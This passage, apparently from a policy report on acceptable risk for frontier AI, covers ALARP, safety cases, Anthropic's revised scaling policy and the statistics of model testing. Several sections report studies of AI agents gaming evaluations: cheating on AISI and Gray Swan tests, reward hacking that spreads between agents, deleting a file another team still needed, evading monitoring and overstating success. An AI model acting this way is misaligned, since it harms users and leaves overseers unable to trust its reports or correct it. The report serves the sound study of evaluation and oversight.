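British safety regulation uses a different test, "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). A developer must keep reducing the risk until the cost of the next measure would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. If closer monitoring of accounts would halve Alder's risk for $20 million a year, it would prevent five expected deaths annually at $4 million each, and the developer would struggle to justify refusing it. The developer could reasonably omit a further measure that costs $2 billion a year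 and removes 1 percent of the remaining risk, because it would cost $40 billion per death prevented.

Feakins and colleagues favor ALARP partly because multiplying probability by severity doesn't work for human extinction. If the severity is effectively infinite, even a negligible probability makes the risk infinite. ALARP avoids this problem because the developer only has to judge whether the next safety measure is reasonably practicable. But if the developer can reasonably do nothing more, ALARP by itself permits a risk of any size. It also depends on the developer's own account of its costs, and a company in a race may count delay as a very large cost.

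A developer can also compare its model with what is already available. If a textbook and a search engine would help an attacker as much as Alder does, withholding Alder achieves little. Comparing a new model with competitors' models is more troubling. Stelling and colleagues found clauses in the policies of OpenAI and Anthropic that allowed each company to judge its safeguards partly by what competitors do, and warned that standards could fall across the industry. If five companies in turn release a model 10 percent riskier than the riskiest one on the market, each can truthfully say that it added little, but the risk from the riskiest model will have risen by 61 percent.

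Most developers say they rely on capability thresholds tied to safeguards. If Alder can guide a novice through certain laboratory tasks, its developer must apply a stricter filter and protect the weights against a stated class of thief. The judgment about acceptable risk is built into this pairing, because someone decided earlier that the filter is good enough for that ability. Nobody then has to estimate the number of attackers on the day of the decision. Stelling and colleagues found that no company had properly shown that its pairings keep residual risk below a stated level.

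It can also be hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, but added that ruling this out required more subjective assessments than it would like. A cautious developer that is unsure can act as if the model has crossed the threshold. According to Bengio and colleagues, three leading companies did this in 2025, strengthening their safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that their new models would help someone make biological weapons.

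### Safety cases

Whichever criterion a developer uses, the developer has to show other people that the model meets it. One way is to write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Britain requires safety cases from offshore operators. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to Britain's nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. The reasoning was that a regulator can set goals, but the firms that build and run a system know best how to reach them, especially where technology changes faster than detailed rules. British railways adopted safety cases after fatal accidents in the 1980s, and the managers of high-rise housing are the most recent to do so, after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in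 2017.

Two proposals from 2024 did much to bring safety cases to frontier AI. Clymer and colleagues popularized several types of argument, including that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would contain it if it tried, and that it would not try. Feakins and colleagues note that researchers at the UK AI Security Institute built their own templates on these arguments. Buhl and colleagues described how a company or regulator could use a safety case to make a decision, and divided the case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence.

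A very short one for Alder might read:

- *Scope:* This case covers the current version of Alder, with its filter and account monitoring switched on, for the next 12 months.
- *Claim:* Releasing Alder will cause no more than one additional attack per century.
- *Argument:* Without safeguards, Alder would cause one additional attack every five years. An attacker needs several answers that the filter is designed to block. Getting past it takes skill and time, and monitoring catches most people who keep trying. Together these measures stop at least 95 percent of the attempts that Alder would otherwise help.
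- *Evidence:* Outside experts needed 45 hours to defeat the filter. A laboratory trial measured how much Alder helped novices. Staff planted 200 suspicious accounts, and the monitoring system flagged 190.

A reviewer would probably question whether the 45 hours support the 95 percent. The experts' result shows that the filter is hard to defeat, but determined attackers may have months, and one of them could post a working method online. The developer would have to explain why 95 percent still follows. Buhl and colleagues regard this explanation as the main difference between a safety case and a collection of test results. The reviewer should assume that the system is unsafe until the argument succeeds. A developer must also do more than show that it followed its own policy. It must explain why following the policy makes the model safe enough.

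### Nimrod and the danger of paperwork

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refueling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, and Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) concluded that preparing it had been the best opportunity to discover the design flaws behind the fire. The people responsible missed that opportunity because they assumed that an aircraft with some 30 years of service must be safe, and they used the safety case only to document that assumption.

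Habli and colleagues cite Nimrod as an example of what happens when an organization adopts safety cases without the attitude that should go with them. They also acknowledge a lack of robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation. Organizations adopt them because the idea looks sensible. Buhl and colleagues add that most practitioners consider safety cases effective, but this is weak evidence because practitioners presumably thought the same before Nimrod.

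Feakins and colleagues worry that frontier AI is heading for the same kind of "paper safety". They think that in much of the work since Clymer and colleagues, the developer trains a model, tests it, finds no serious problem and only then argues that release is safe. Aerospace engineers test too, but their confidence in an engine comes mostly from decisions they made while designing it. Feakins and colleagues think a safety case should begin before development and continue until the system is retired.

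The comparison with aircraft is only partly fair. An engineer can calculate what a thicker fan blade will do, but AI developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, so some of the safety argument has to wait until then. Buhl and colleagues also recognized that safety cases can start before development, although they chose deployment as their main example.

But developers make important choices early, such as which data to leave out, how to secure the weights and whether to use a design that makes the model's reasoning harder to read. If the safety case starts at deployment, nobody has to defend those choices while they are still easy to change. By deployment, the company has also paid for the training run and wants the safety case to support releasing the model. This is the strongest part of the critique, and it applies whether or not AI resembles aviation.

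Starting earlier would not settle how much risk is acceptable, though. In an example from Feakins and colleagues, a model has learned about dangerous weapons from its training data. The developer trains it to refuse harmful requests, then adds another layer of training to catch what the first one misses. The record of this work shows that the developer took care, but it includes no estimate of the chance that someone still gets a harmful answer, so a reader cannot tell whether the remaining risk is within a given limit.

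Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects to safety cases on different grounds. As Feakins and colleagues report it, Greenblatt thinks they have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. This could happen because an employee whose job is to argue that a model is safe will look harder for supporting evidence than for problems, and may come to believe the argument. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case involves gathering evidence about risk throughout development. Even if developers do this, the person writing the safety case still knows which conclusion the company wants.

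One remedy is a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Clymer and colleagues suggested that reviewers consider one alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues respond that Britain's defense ministry reviewed and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases rather than accompany them. That history doesn't show that the idea would fail for AI, where the evidence is much less settled than for most military equipment.

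Anthropic now publishes something between the two. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a Risk Report every three to six months and commits the company to significant effort in investigating "the case for risk". In practice the result looks a lot like a safety case. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out eight numbered claims about misaligned models, which pursue goals their developer did not intend. It also lists the argument's limitations and includes a review by the company's own model, Claude. The claims use words instead of probabilities. One is that catastrophic harm from unknown and pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated", which readers cannot compare with a limit of 1 in 10 million.

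METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section of Anthropic's risk report on AI systems that speed up AI research, with access to a private version and other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An informed outsider can accept a developer's conclusion about risk and still doubt its judgment about whether a threshold has been crossed, which is the sort of challenge that Greenblatt's objection calls for. However, the review appeared on November 5 and covered the models that Anthropic had on July 15, a delay that fits Feakins and colleagues' complaint.

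### What developers commit to

Most companies set out their approach in a safety framework, which covers all their frontier models, whereas a safety case covers one system. Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. A company that matched the best of the 12 on each criterion would have scored 54 percent.

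The scores were especially low on acceptable risk:

- No company expressed its tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not say what probability of it would be acceptable.
- No company set a measurable limit for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for people trying to defeat them.
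- Many capability thresholds relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without explaining what would count as meaningful.
- Almost no company described seeking outside advice or public input on how much risk to accept.

The last finding is awkward because the public bears much of the risk. Feakins and colleagues write that users and regulators, as well as developers, need to decide how much residual risk to tolerate. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision.

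The scores measure what companies wrote down, and their practice may be better or worse. They also depend more on whether a commitment exists than on how good it is. The criteria come from an earlier proposal that shares an author with the study, so a company could dispute them. Stelling and colleagues think that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But the numbers are missing however the criteria are weighted. Bengio and colleagues likewise found that companies often leave their risk thresholds implicit in the measures they choose, such as restricting access or delaying a release.

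The frameworks also leave companies free to choose what to do if their safeguards prove inadequate. Four companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, shared the highest score for promising to stop in that situation, but they received only half marks. xAI's policy was only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" in some circumstances, which gives outsiders very little basis for predicting what it will do.

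### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks in 2023. It described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. Many readers took this as a promise to pause if the safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed that commitment. The company kept its existing protections and moved many of the stricter measures it had planned for more capable models into a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

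The main reason Anthropic gave was competition. If one careful developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses influence and the ability to do safety research. In Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive says it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

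A post from Anthropic (2026) gives further reasons. The thresholds were much more ambiguous than the company had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models had arrived by the time such studies finished. The political climate had also turned against regulation. Some of the protections in the old policy might be impossible for one company to provide. The think tank RAND had described its highest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible".

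Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, report the argument that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. The same problem affects any acceptance criterion that a company applies to itself.

The argument from competition can be correct even if the risk is unacceptable by every criterion above, because it compares releasing the model with letting a less careful company lead. Under the new policy, Anthropic must report both the absolute risk from its models and their contribution relative to competitors' models. If the relative comparison plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the report must be approved by the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest. A Risk Report could therefore conclude that the danger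 is high and that Anthropic will still go ahead.

Some commitments to delay remain, but they depend on competitors' progress and protections. Anthropic will delay if it has a clear lead in developing a highly capable model and cannot make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and its own protections are weaker than theirs. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition is met.

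Critics saw a broken promise. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes outsiders who concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments are worth anything. Criticism widened in November, when a statement attacking Anthropic's risk-taking drew more than 1,000 signatories (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*).

Williams and Freund, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, were critical at first but became more favorable. They point out that the old commitment was weaker than it looked, because since 2024 a footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protection. They prefer an honest statement of what the company will do to a promise it would not keep, and they value the new reports.

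But they think the old promise had benefits. A pause would have been a costly and therefore believable signal that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and breaking the promise would have attracted public scrutiny. A Risk Report that admits to high risk while justifying release would draw much less attention. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency, and that Anthropic still mostly evaluates its own work.

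Anthropic has kept revising the policy. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that the company remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, and Anthropic's policy page (2026) lists three more versions by July. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, used *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) to call for slower capability gains. Eadicicco (2026) reports that on November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Lotz (2026) reports that training was also delayed.

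The pause is evidence against critics who expected the company never to let safety interfere with business. But outsiders can rely on it less than on a binding rule, because the company is also free to resume. Amodei seems to recognize this difference. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says the danger from a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back", and sets out principles for legislation alongside the company's voluntary steps.

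## What must each approach be able to measure?

A law that holds a model back needs a trigger that somebody can measure, and so does a company's promise to do the same.

A certifier needs a test that gives nearly the same answer every time and has a known error rate. It also needs a reason for where it sets the pass mark, and evidence that passing the test predicts safety, which is usually the hardest part. This was a problem for a US *Salmonella* standard for ground beef in the Supreme Beef case of 2001, because a failed test did not show that the plant itself was insanitary.

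A developer managing risk has to estimate how often real use will lead to harm and how bad the harm will be. It doesn't need a pass mark for this, but it does need more than a test score, which measures neither. It also has to state its uncertainty honestly. For Alder, four inputs were each uncertain by a factor of ten, so the estimate ranged from one attack a year to one in 10,000 years.

### Where to put a pass mark

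Suppose a rule aims to keep out models that answer 2 percent or more of hazardous requests. A laboratory draws 500 requests at random from a large pool, and a model passes if it wrongly answers five or fewer. If each request is an independent trial with the same chance of failure, *p*, the chance of passing is:

P(pass) = Σ C(500, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 0 to 5

Here C(500, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the 500 trials fail. A model with a true failure rate of 0.8 percent fails four times on average and passes the test about 79 percent of the time. A model with a true rate of 2 percent fails ten times on average and passes about 7 percent of the time.

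So the test rejects the better model about one time in five, which hurts the developer and the customers who have to wait. It also passes the worse model about one time in 15, which hurts the public.

| Test | Chance that a 0.8% model passes | Chance that a 2% model passes |
|---|---|---|
| 500 trials, at most 5 failures | 79% | 7% |
| 500 trials, at most 2 failures | 24% | 0.3% |
| 2,000 trials, at most 25 failures | 99% | Under 1% |

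Lowering the mark to two failures better protects the public from unsafe systems, but makes it more likely that a developer's safe system will fail. Running more trials can reduce both errors, but somebody has to pay for them. A regulator can use statistics to estimate how likely each error is, but not to decide how to divide the risk fairly between developers and everyone else.

Retakes can make a pass unreliable. If the developer of the 2 percent model can take a new test after each failure, without changing the model, it has about an even chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. A certifier therefore needs to know about every attempt, including any the developer ran privately.

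### The rule of three

A perfect score doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. Suppose a model gets through *n* trials without a failure. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, which gives the rule of three, *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 500 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.6 percent.

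Suppose a harm must be rarer than one in a billion uses. If people use a model a billion times a day, that limit still allows nearly one such harm every day. Under the rule of three, showing that the model meets the limit requires 3 billion trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7 billion trials.

A developer could run that many trials, since 3 billion answers at one cent each cost $30 million. Grading them is harder. An automatic grader that catches only half of the dangerous answers doubles the number of trials needed, to 6 billion. If it also flags one in 100,000 harmless answers, experts must read 60,000 false alarms. And if the grader never recognizes some kind of dangerous answer, running more trials won't reveal it.

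### Why testing alone cannot show extreme reliability

Aviation engineers ran into this limit decades ago. The usual requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) examined whether anyone could show that complex software meets such a target.

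They considered an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for *t*₀ hours without failing. On their assumptions, the chance that it runs for another *t* hours without failing is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*), so the observer should give even odds that it will run for as long again. To give even odds on another billion hours, the observer would have to watch the program run without failing for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

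Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991). For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average to see one failure. Stopping the test at that first failure would still leave a large chance of accepting an unreliable system or rejecting a reliable one. Butler and Finelli also raised the marking problem, since testers must work out whether each output is correct.

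Fixing faults as they appear brings diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini analyzed test data from a command and control system. At the 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. By the 130th, the ratio had risen to 70. Common faults show up early and engineers remove them, which leaves the rare ones. In data from some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

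A repair can also introduce a new fault, so a careful tester has to build up a new test record after each repair. This matters even more when a developer retrains a model after a failed test, since retraining may change behavior unrelated to the failure.

A certificate for a developer's process is the same kind of evidence as a good track record, and it leaves some doubt about the next model. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, an observer with no other information should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten safe models in a row, the chance that the eleventh is unsafe is still about 8 percent.

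*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-critical electronics, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level even though it recognizes that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Formal proof would avoid the need for so many trials, but no proof method works on a whole frontier model.

Another option is to combine safeguards and estimate how often they all fail by multiplying their miss rates. If a model's own refusals, a filter and account monitoring each miss one attempt in 1,000, all three will miss the same attempt once in a billion, but only if their misses are unrelated. Bengio and colleagues report that AI developers are adopting such layers, a strategy known as defence-in-depth.

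Butler and Finelli studied the version of this idea that aviation engineers had considered, in which separate teams write three programs and the system follows the majority. Suppose each program fails once in a million runs and the system runs once a second. If the failures are independent, the chance of a system failure in an hour is about one in 100 million. If they aren't, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about one in 100. Showing by experiment that the failures are independent enough takes as much testing as showing that the whole system is safe.

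Littlewood and Strigini argued that we should expect failures to coincide because some inputs are harder than others for every version. A request disguised as dialogue in a novel might well get past both Alder and a filter trained on similar examples. Layers still help, often a lot, but a developer can't justify a claim of a one-in-a-billion miss rate by multiplying the layers' separate miss rates.

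### When people look for the failures

These calculations assume that the trials resemble real use and that each has the same chance of failing, regardless of what happened in the others. Littlewood and Strigini warned that even for ordinary software, nobody could use a reliability figure from one environment to predict performance in another. The problem is worse with misuse, because the user chooses inputs to make the system fail.

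Suppose only one phrasing in a billion gets Alder to explain how to grow a dangerous virus. A laboratory that tests 500 phrasings at random will almost certainly find none that work. An attacker instead keeps whatever partly works, changes it and tries again, and may then post the successful version online. For everyone who reads the post, the failure rate rises from one in a billion to nearly 100%, though Alder is the same model that the laboratory tested.

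Attackers also differ greatly in skill. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the company's safety tests, includes results from its competitions, in which people try to break models. In one tally, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, and 2.8 percent of the attempts succeeded. About three-quarters of the participants never succeeded, while the rest averaged more than 130 successes each, so the overall rate doesn't describe either group.

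Failures can spread between AI agents too. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents using six frontier models. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94 percent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat get accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. A certifier that tests agents one at a time could pass a model that cheats most of the time in a team.

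A certifier can hire skilled attackers instead of sampling requests. The certificate would then have to list who attacked, for how long and with what tools, and it would no longer include a failure rate for ordinary use. A developer managing risk can use the attackers' results more flexibly, but it has to estimate how many people with similar skills exist and whether they will share what they find.

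### Does the test measure the right thing?

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. A model that finds the answer key to a hacking test, for example, can get full marks without hacking anything. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) treats this as a routine problem. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations.

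The Chinese technology writer 茄子 (2026) reports in *最新安全评估报告* that five models each made 475 runs in AISI's cybersecurity tests, and the share with attempted cheating ranged from 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. Some models searched the internet for existing solutions, and some attacked systems outside the task. They did not always admit to cheating when asked, and reading their written reasoning did not catch every case. AISI's researchers check runs by hand before publishing capability results.

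Cheating tends to make a model look more capable than it is, while poor elicitation makes it look less capable. Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out a model's full abilities by writing good prompts, giving it tools or allowing it more attempts. A tester who spends an afternoon on Alder may conclude that it can't design an experiment, while one who spends a month building tools around it finds that it can. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test.

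A certifier has to standardize the prompts, tools and time used for elicitation, or a second laboratory will not get the same result. A risk manager's elicitation has to match what attackers will do, which changes as they improve. A test that stays the same for two years is good for comparing models but gets worse at predicting what someone could do with them.

### The trial with 153 novices

Frontier models have outscored experts on written tests of biology, including laboratory troubleshooting. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) used a real laboratory to try to find out whether this means the models could help a beginner make a virus.

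The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no hands-on experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them all four hours of training in using AI models. They then randomly assigned 76 to use only the ordinary internet and 77 to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to find their own methods and choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each came from.

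The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The results are therefore consistent with the models cutting a novice's chances by three-quarters, but also with the models multiplying them by more than two and a half.

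Other results weakly suggested that the models helped. In the AI group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. In an unplanned analysis, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

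The written tests suggested that the models would help much more. Hong and colleagues think this is because experts write the questions, and they know what to ask and can spot a wrong answer, while novices often can't do either. The models frequently suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials. Participants also may not have gotten all the help the models could give, since 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image. But people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

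Suppose a certification rule passed a model if novices did not succeed significantly more often with it than without it. The result of Hong and colleagues' trial would count as a pass, but they calculate that, because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Under such a rule, a developer that spent less on its trial would be more likely to pass a dangerous model.

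A better rule would require the top of the confidence interval to fall below a limit. This result would pass if the limit were a threefold increase but fail if it were twofold. A more decisive trial would have to be much bigger. By a standard calculation, it would need more than 300 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in success from 6.6 to 13.2 percent. The certifier would also need a separate trial for each model, because participants in this trial could switch freely between the three companies' products.

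Alder's developer could use the same data without any pass mark. Its worked estimate assumed that Alder's help adds 2 percentage points to an attacker's chance of success, and its pessimistic guess was 20 points. The trial's results are consistent with anything from about 10 points of hindrance to 7 points of help. For novices using mid-2025 models, the developer can therefore keep its central guess and treat 20 points as unlikely. It has learned little about trained biologists or about later models, particularly if model abilities can jump suddenly. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of worst-case risk.

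The developer can also consider the 21 intermediate steps, which a certifier bound to the main measure could not. Given that freedom, a company eager to release would quote the ratio of 0.79, while a critic would quote the intermediate steps. Registering the main measure in advance, as Hong and colleagues did, makes such selection easier to see.

The trial also shows that expert judgment can be unreliable, though it supplies most of the numbers in a risk estimate when nobody has run an experiment. In a survey, specialists and skilled forecasters predicted that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group would finish the core tasks. The researchers had assumed 18.8 and 40.4 percent when planning the trial. Both sets of forecasts were much too high, and both predicted that AI would more than double the success rate.

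### What a pass mark for cheating would sort

Gray Swan's tracker provides a measurement that is easy to repeat but has no natural pass mark. Its reward hacking test covers 20 models and reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan runs each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

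This table applies three possible pass marks to seven of the models, using rates from Gray Swan and Faisal.

| Model | Cheating rate | Mark of 1% | Mark of 5% | Mark of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
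| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Any of these marks separates the models at the top of the table from those at the bottom, and chance is very unlikely to explain gaps that large. The sorting is much less certain for models in the middle. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. With a mark of 5 percent, the model passes on its measured rate but fails if the certifier requires the whole interval to be below the mark.

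Setting the mark at about 30 percent would make the test reliable, because few models would be borderline, but it would also pass an agent that cheats in a quarter of its tasks, which nobody thinks is safe. The tracker's figures don't show how much cheating a user can tolerate, and that surely differs between tidying a disk and running a power station.

An average can also hide where the failures are. A model that cheats one time in five in a single scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8 percent, but someone whose work resembled that scenario would face a rate of 20 percent. Passing a test for cheating is also little evidence of how a model handles other hazards. Faisal reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had the lowest cheating rates, but that Google's newest models were among the best at resisting instructions that an attacker had hidden in web pages or files.

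A risk manager would rather know how often agents misbehave at work. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of agents evading monitoring in about 2 percent of them. Severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success were about as common. These rates are closer to the likelihood of misbehavior in actual use, but they may differ in other workplaces because the sessions came from one public dataset and from Transluce, the organization that ran the study.

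Complaints are much less useful for this purpose. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 unverified user reports and rates 3.4 percent of them as severe. Nobody knows the total number of uses from which those reports came, so a developer can't calculate how often the problems occur. The developer can still use the reports to find hazards that its own staff haven't thought of.

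### When testers disagree

Gray Swan's figures for how often AI agents cheat range from 0.8 to 62.8 percent, and AISI's range from 7.8 to 14.1 percent. In Vaid's experiments, agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33 percent of them cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Zhang found severe cases of each behavior in about 2 percent of sessions.

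These results don't contradict each other, because the models, tasks and definitions of cheating all differ. But if a law only required agents to cheat in fewer than 5 percent of runs, a developer could get the result it wanted by choosing its tester. To prevent this, the law would have to specify the tasks, the definition of cheating and the setting, and each choice would narrow what the certificate covers.

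Assessors can disagree even when they use the same evidence. METR, for example, saw Anthropic's unpublished data and still doubted the company's judgment about a warning threshold. Such disagreement would be a defect in a certification scheme, where two assessors should reach the same verdict, but it is useful in risk management because it shows the decision-maker which judgment the conclusion depends on.

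### What the official institutes are working on

AISI has been trying to make its capability tests more realistic. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose designers planted no weaknesses for a model to exploit. A test with a planted weakness measures how well a model finds that weakness. Zero Energy is closer to what a real attacker faces, and both Astra models solved it.

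AISI ran the test with the models' cyber safeguards disabled and cautions that the results do not reflect performance in public use. A risk manager can use these results to estimate the hazard before safeguards, but then needs separate evidence of how well the safeguards work. A certifier could record that a model solved the network, but someone would still have to decide what should follow from that.

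In the United States, NIST has also been studying how models cheat on evaluations. It links the problem to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for its results and can teach it to exploit loopholes in a task. In January 2026 the agency published draft guidance on running automated benchmark tests of language models. Such guidance mainly helps make tests repeatable and does less to establish whether a good score predicts safety.

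Governments also cooperate through an international network of AI safety institutes, launched in November 2024 and later renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members have run joint exercises in which several institutes test the same models. A certification scheme would need many more of these exercises, because running the same test in several laboratories is the most direct way to find out how much of a score depends on the model and how much on the tester.

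## What does medical device regulation show?

A regulator can avoid deciding how safe is safe enough by asking only whether a new product is as safe as an older one. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has made this comparison for medical devices since 1976. Device makers also follow an international standard for managing risk, so the industry has long experience with both approaches to assurance.

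### Premarket approval and 510(k) clearance

Before 1976, most medical devices went on sale in the United States without any FDA review. A law passed that year divided them into three classes by risk. Tongue depressors are in Class I, powered wheelchairs in Class II and implantable pacemakers in Class III.

The riskiest devices are supposed to go through premarket approval. The manufacturer has to give the FDA reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, normally with data from clinical studies. The case is specific to that product, and FDA staff decide whether to accept it.

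Most of the other devices that the FDA reviews take a quicker route called 510(k) clearance. The manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. Both must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the new device must be as safe and effective as the predicate and must not raise different questions of safety. The FDA can ask for clinical data, but laboratory tests are often enough. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), about a third of devices entering the US market came through 510(k) and only 1 percent through premarket approval. Nearly all the rest were exempt from review.

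Clearance is a form of compliance-based assurance that requires a new device to resemble an earlier one, called the predicate, so it is evidence of safety only if the predicate was safe. The first predicates were devices already on sale in 1976, which nobody had systematically assessed one by one. Later devices could then serve as predicates themselves, so a manufacturer could trace its product's predicates back for decades without reaching a device that anyone had tested properly on patients.

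Small differences can also add up. Suppose each new device fails 5 percent more often than its predicate, a difference too small for laboratory tests to detect. After 20 generations, the newest device would fail about 2.7 times as often as the first.

### A hip with 95 ancestors

In July 2008, the FDA cleared the ASR XL, an artificial hip made by DePuy, without a clinical study. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) uses FDA documents to trace the implant's ancestry through 95 devices and more than five decades. No predicate, or earlier device used for comparison, had all three features that the clearance focused on. The comparison instead matched each feature to different devices, known as split predicates.

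| Feature of the ASR XL | Devices used for comparison | Problem with the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Porous surface that bone can grow into | Mostly hips without metal-on-metal joints | Their designs were substantially different |
| Metal head moving against a metal cup | A chain leading back to three hips from before 1976 | Manufacturers had discontinued all three, which needed repeat surgery much more often than other hips |
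| Very large head, 57 to 63 mm across | Partly devices for partial hip replacement | In those, the head moves against the patient's own cartilage |

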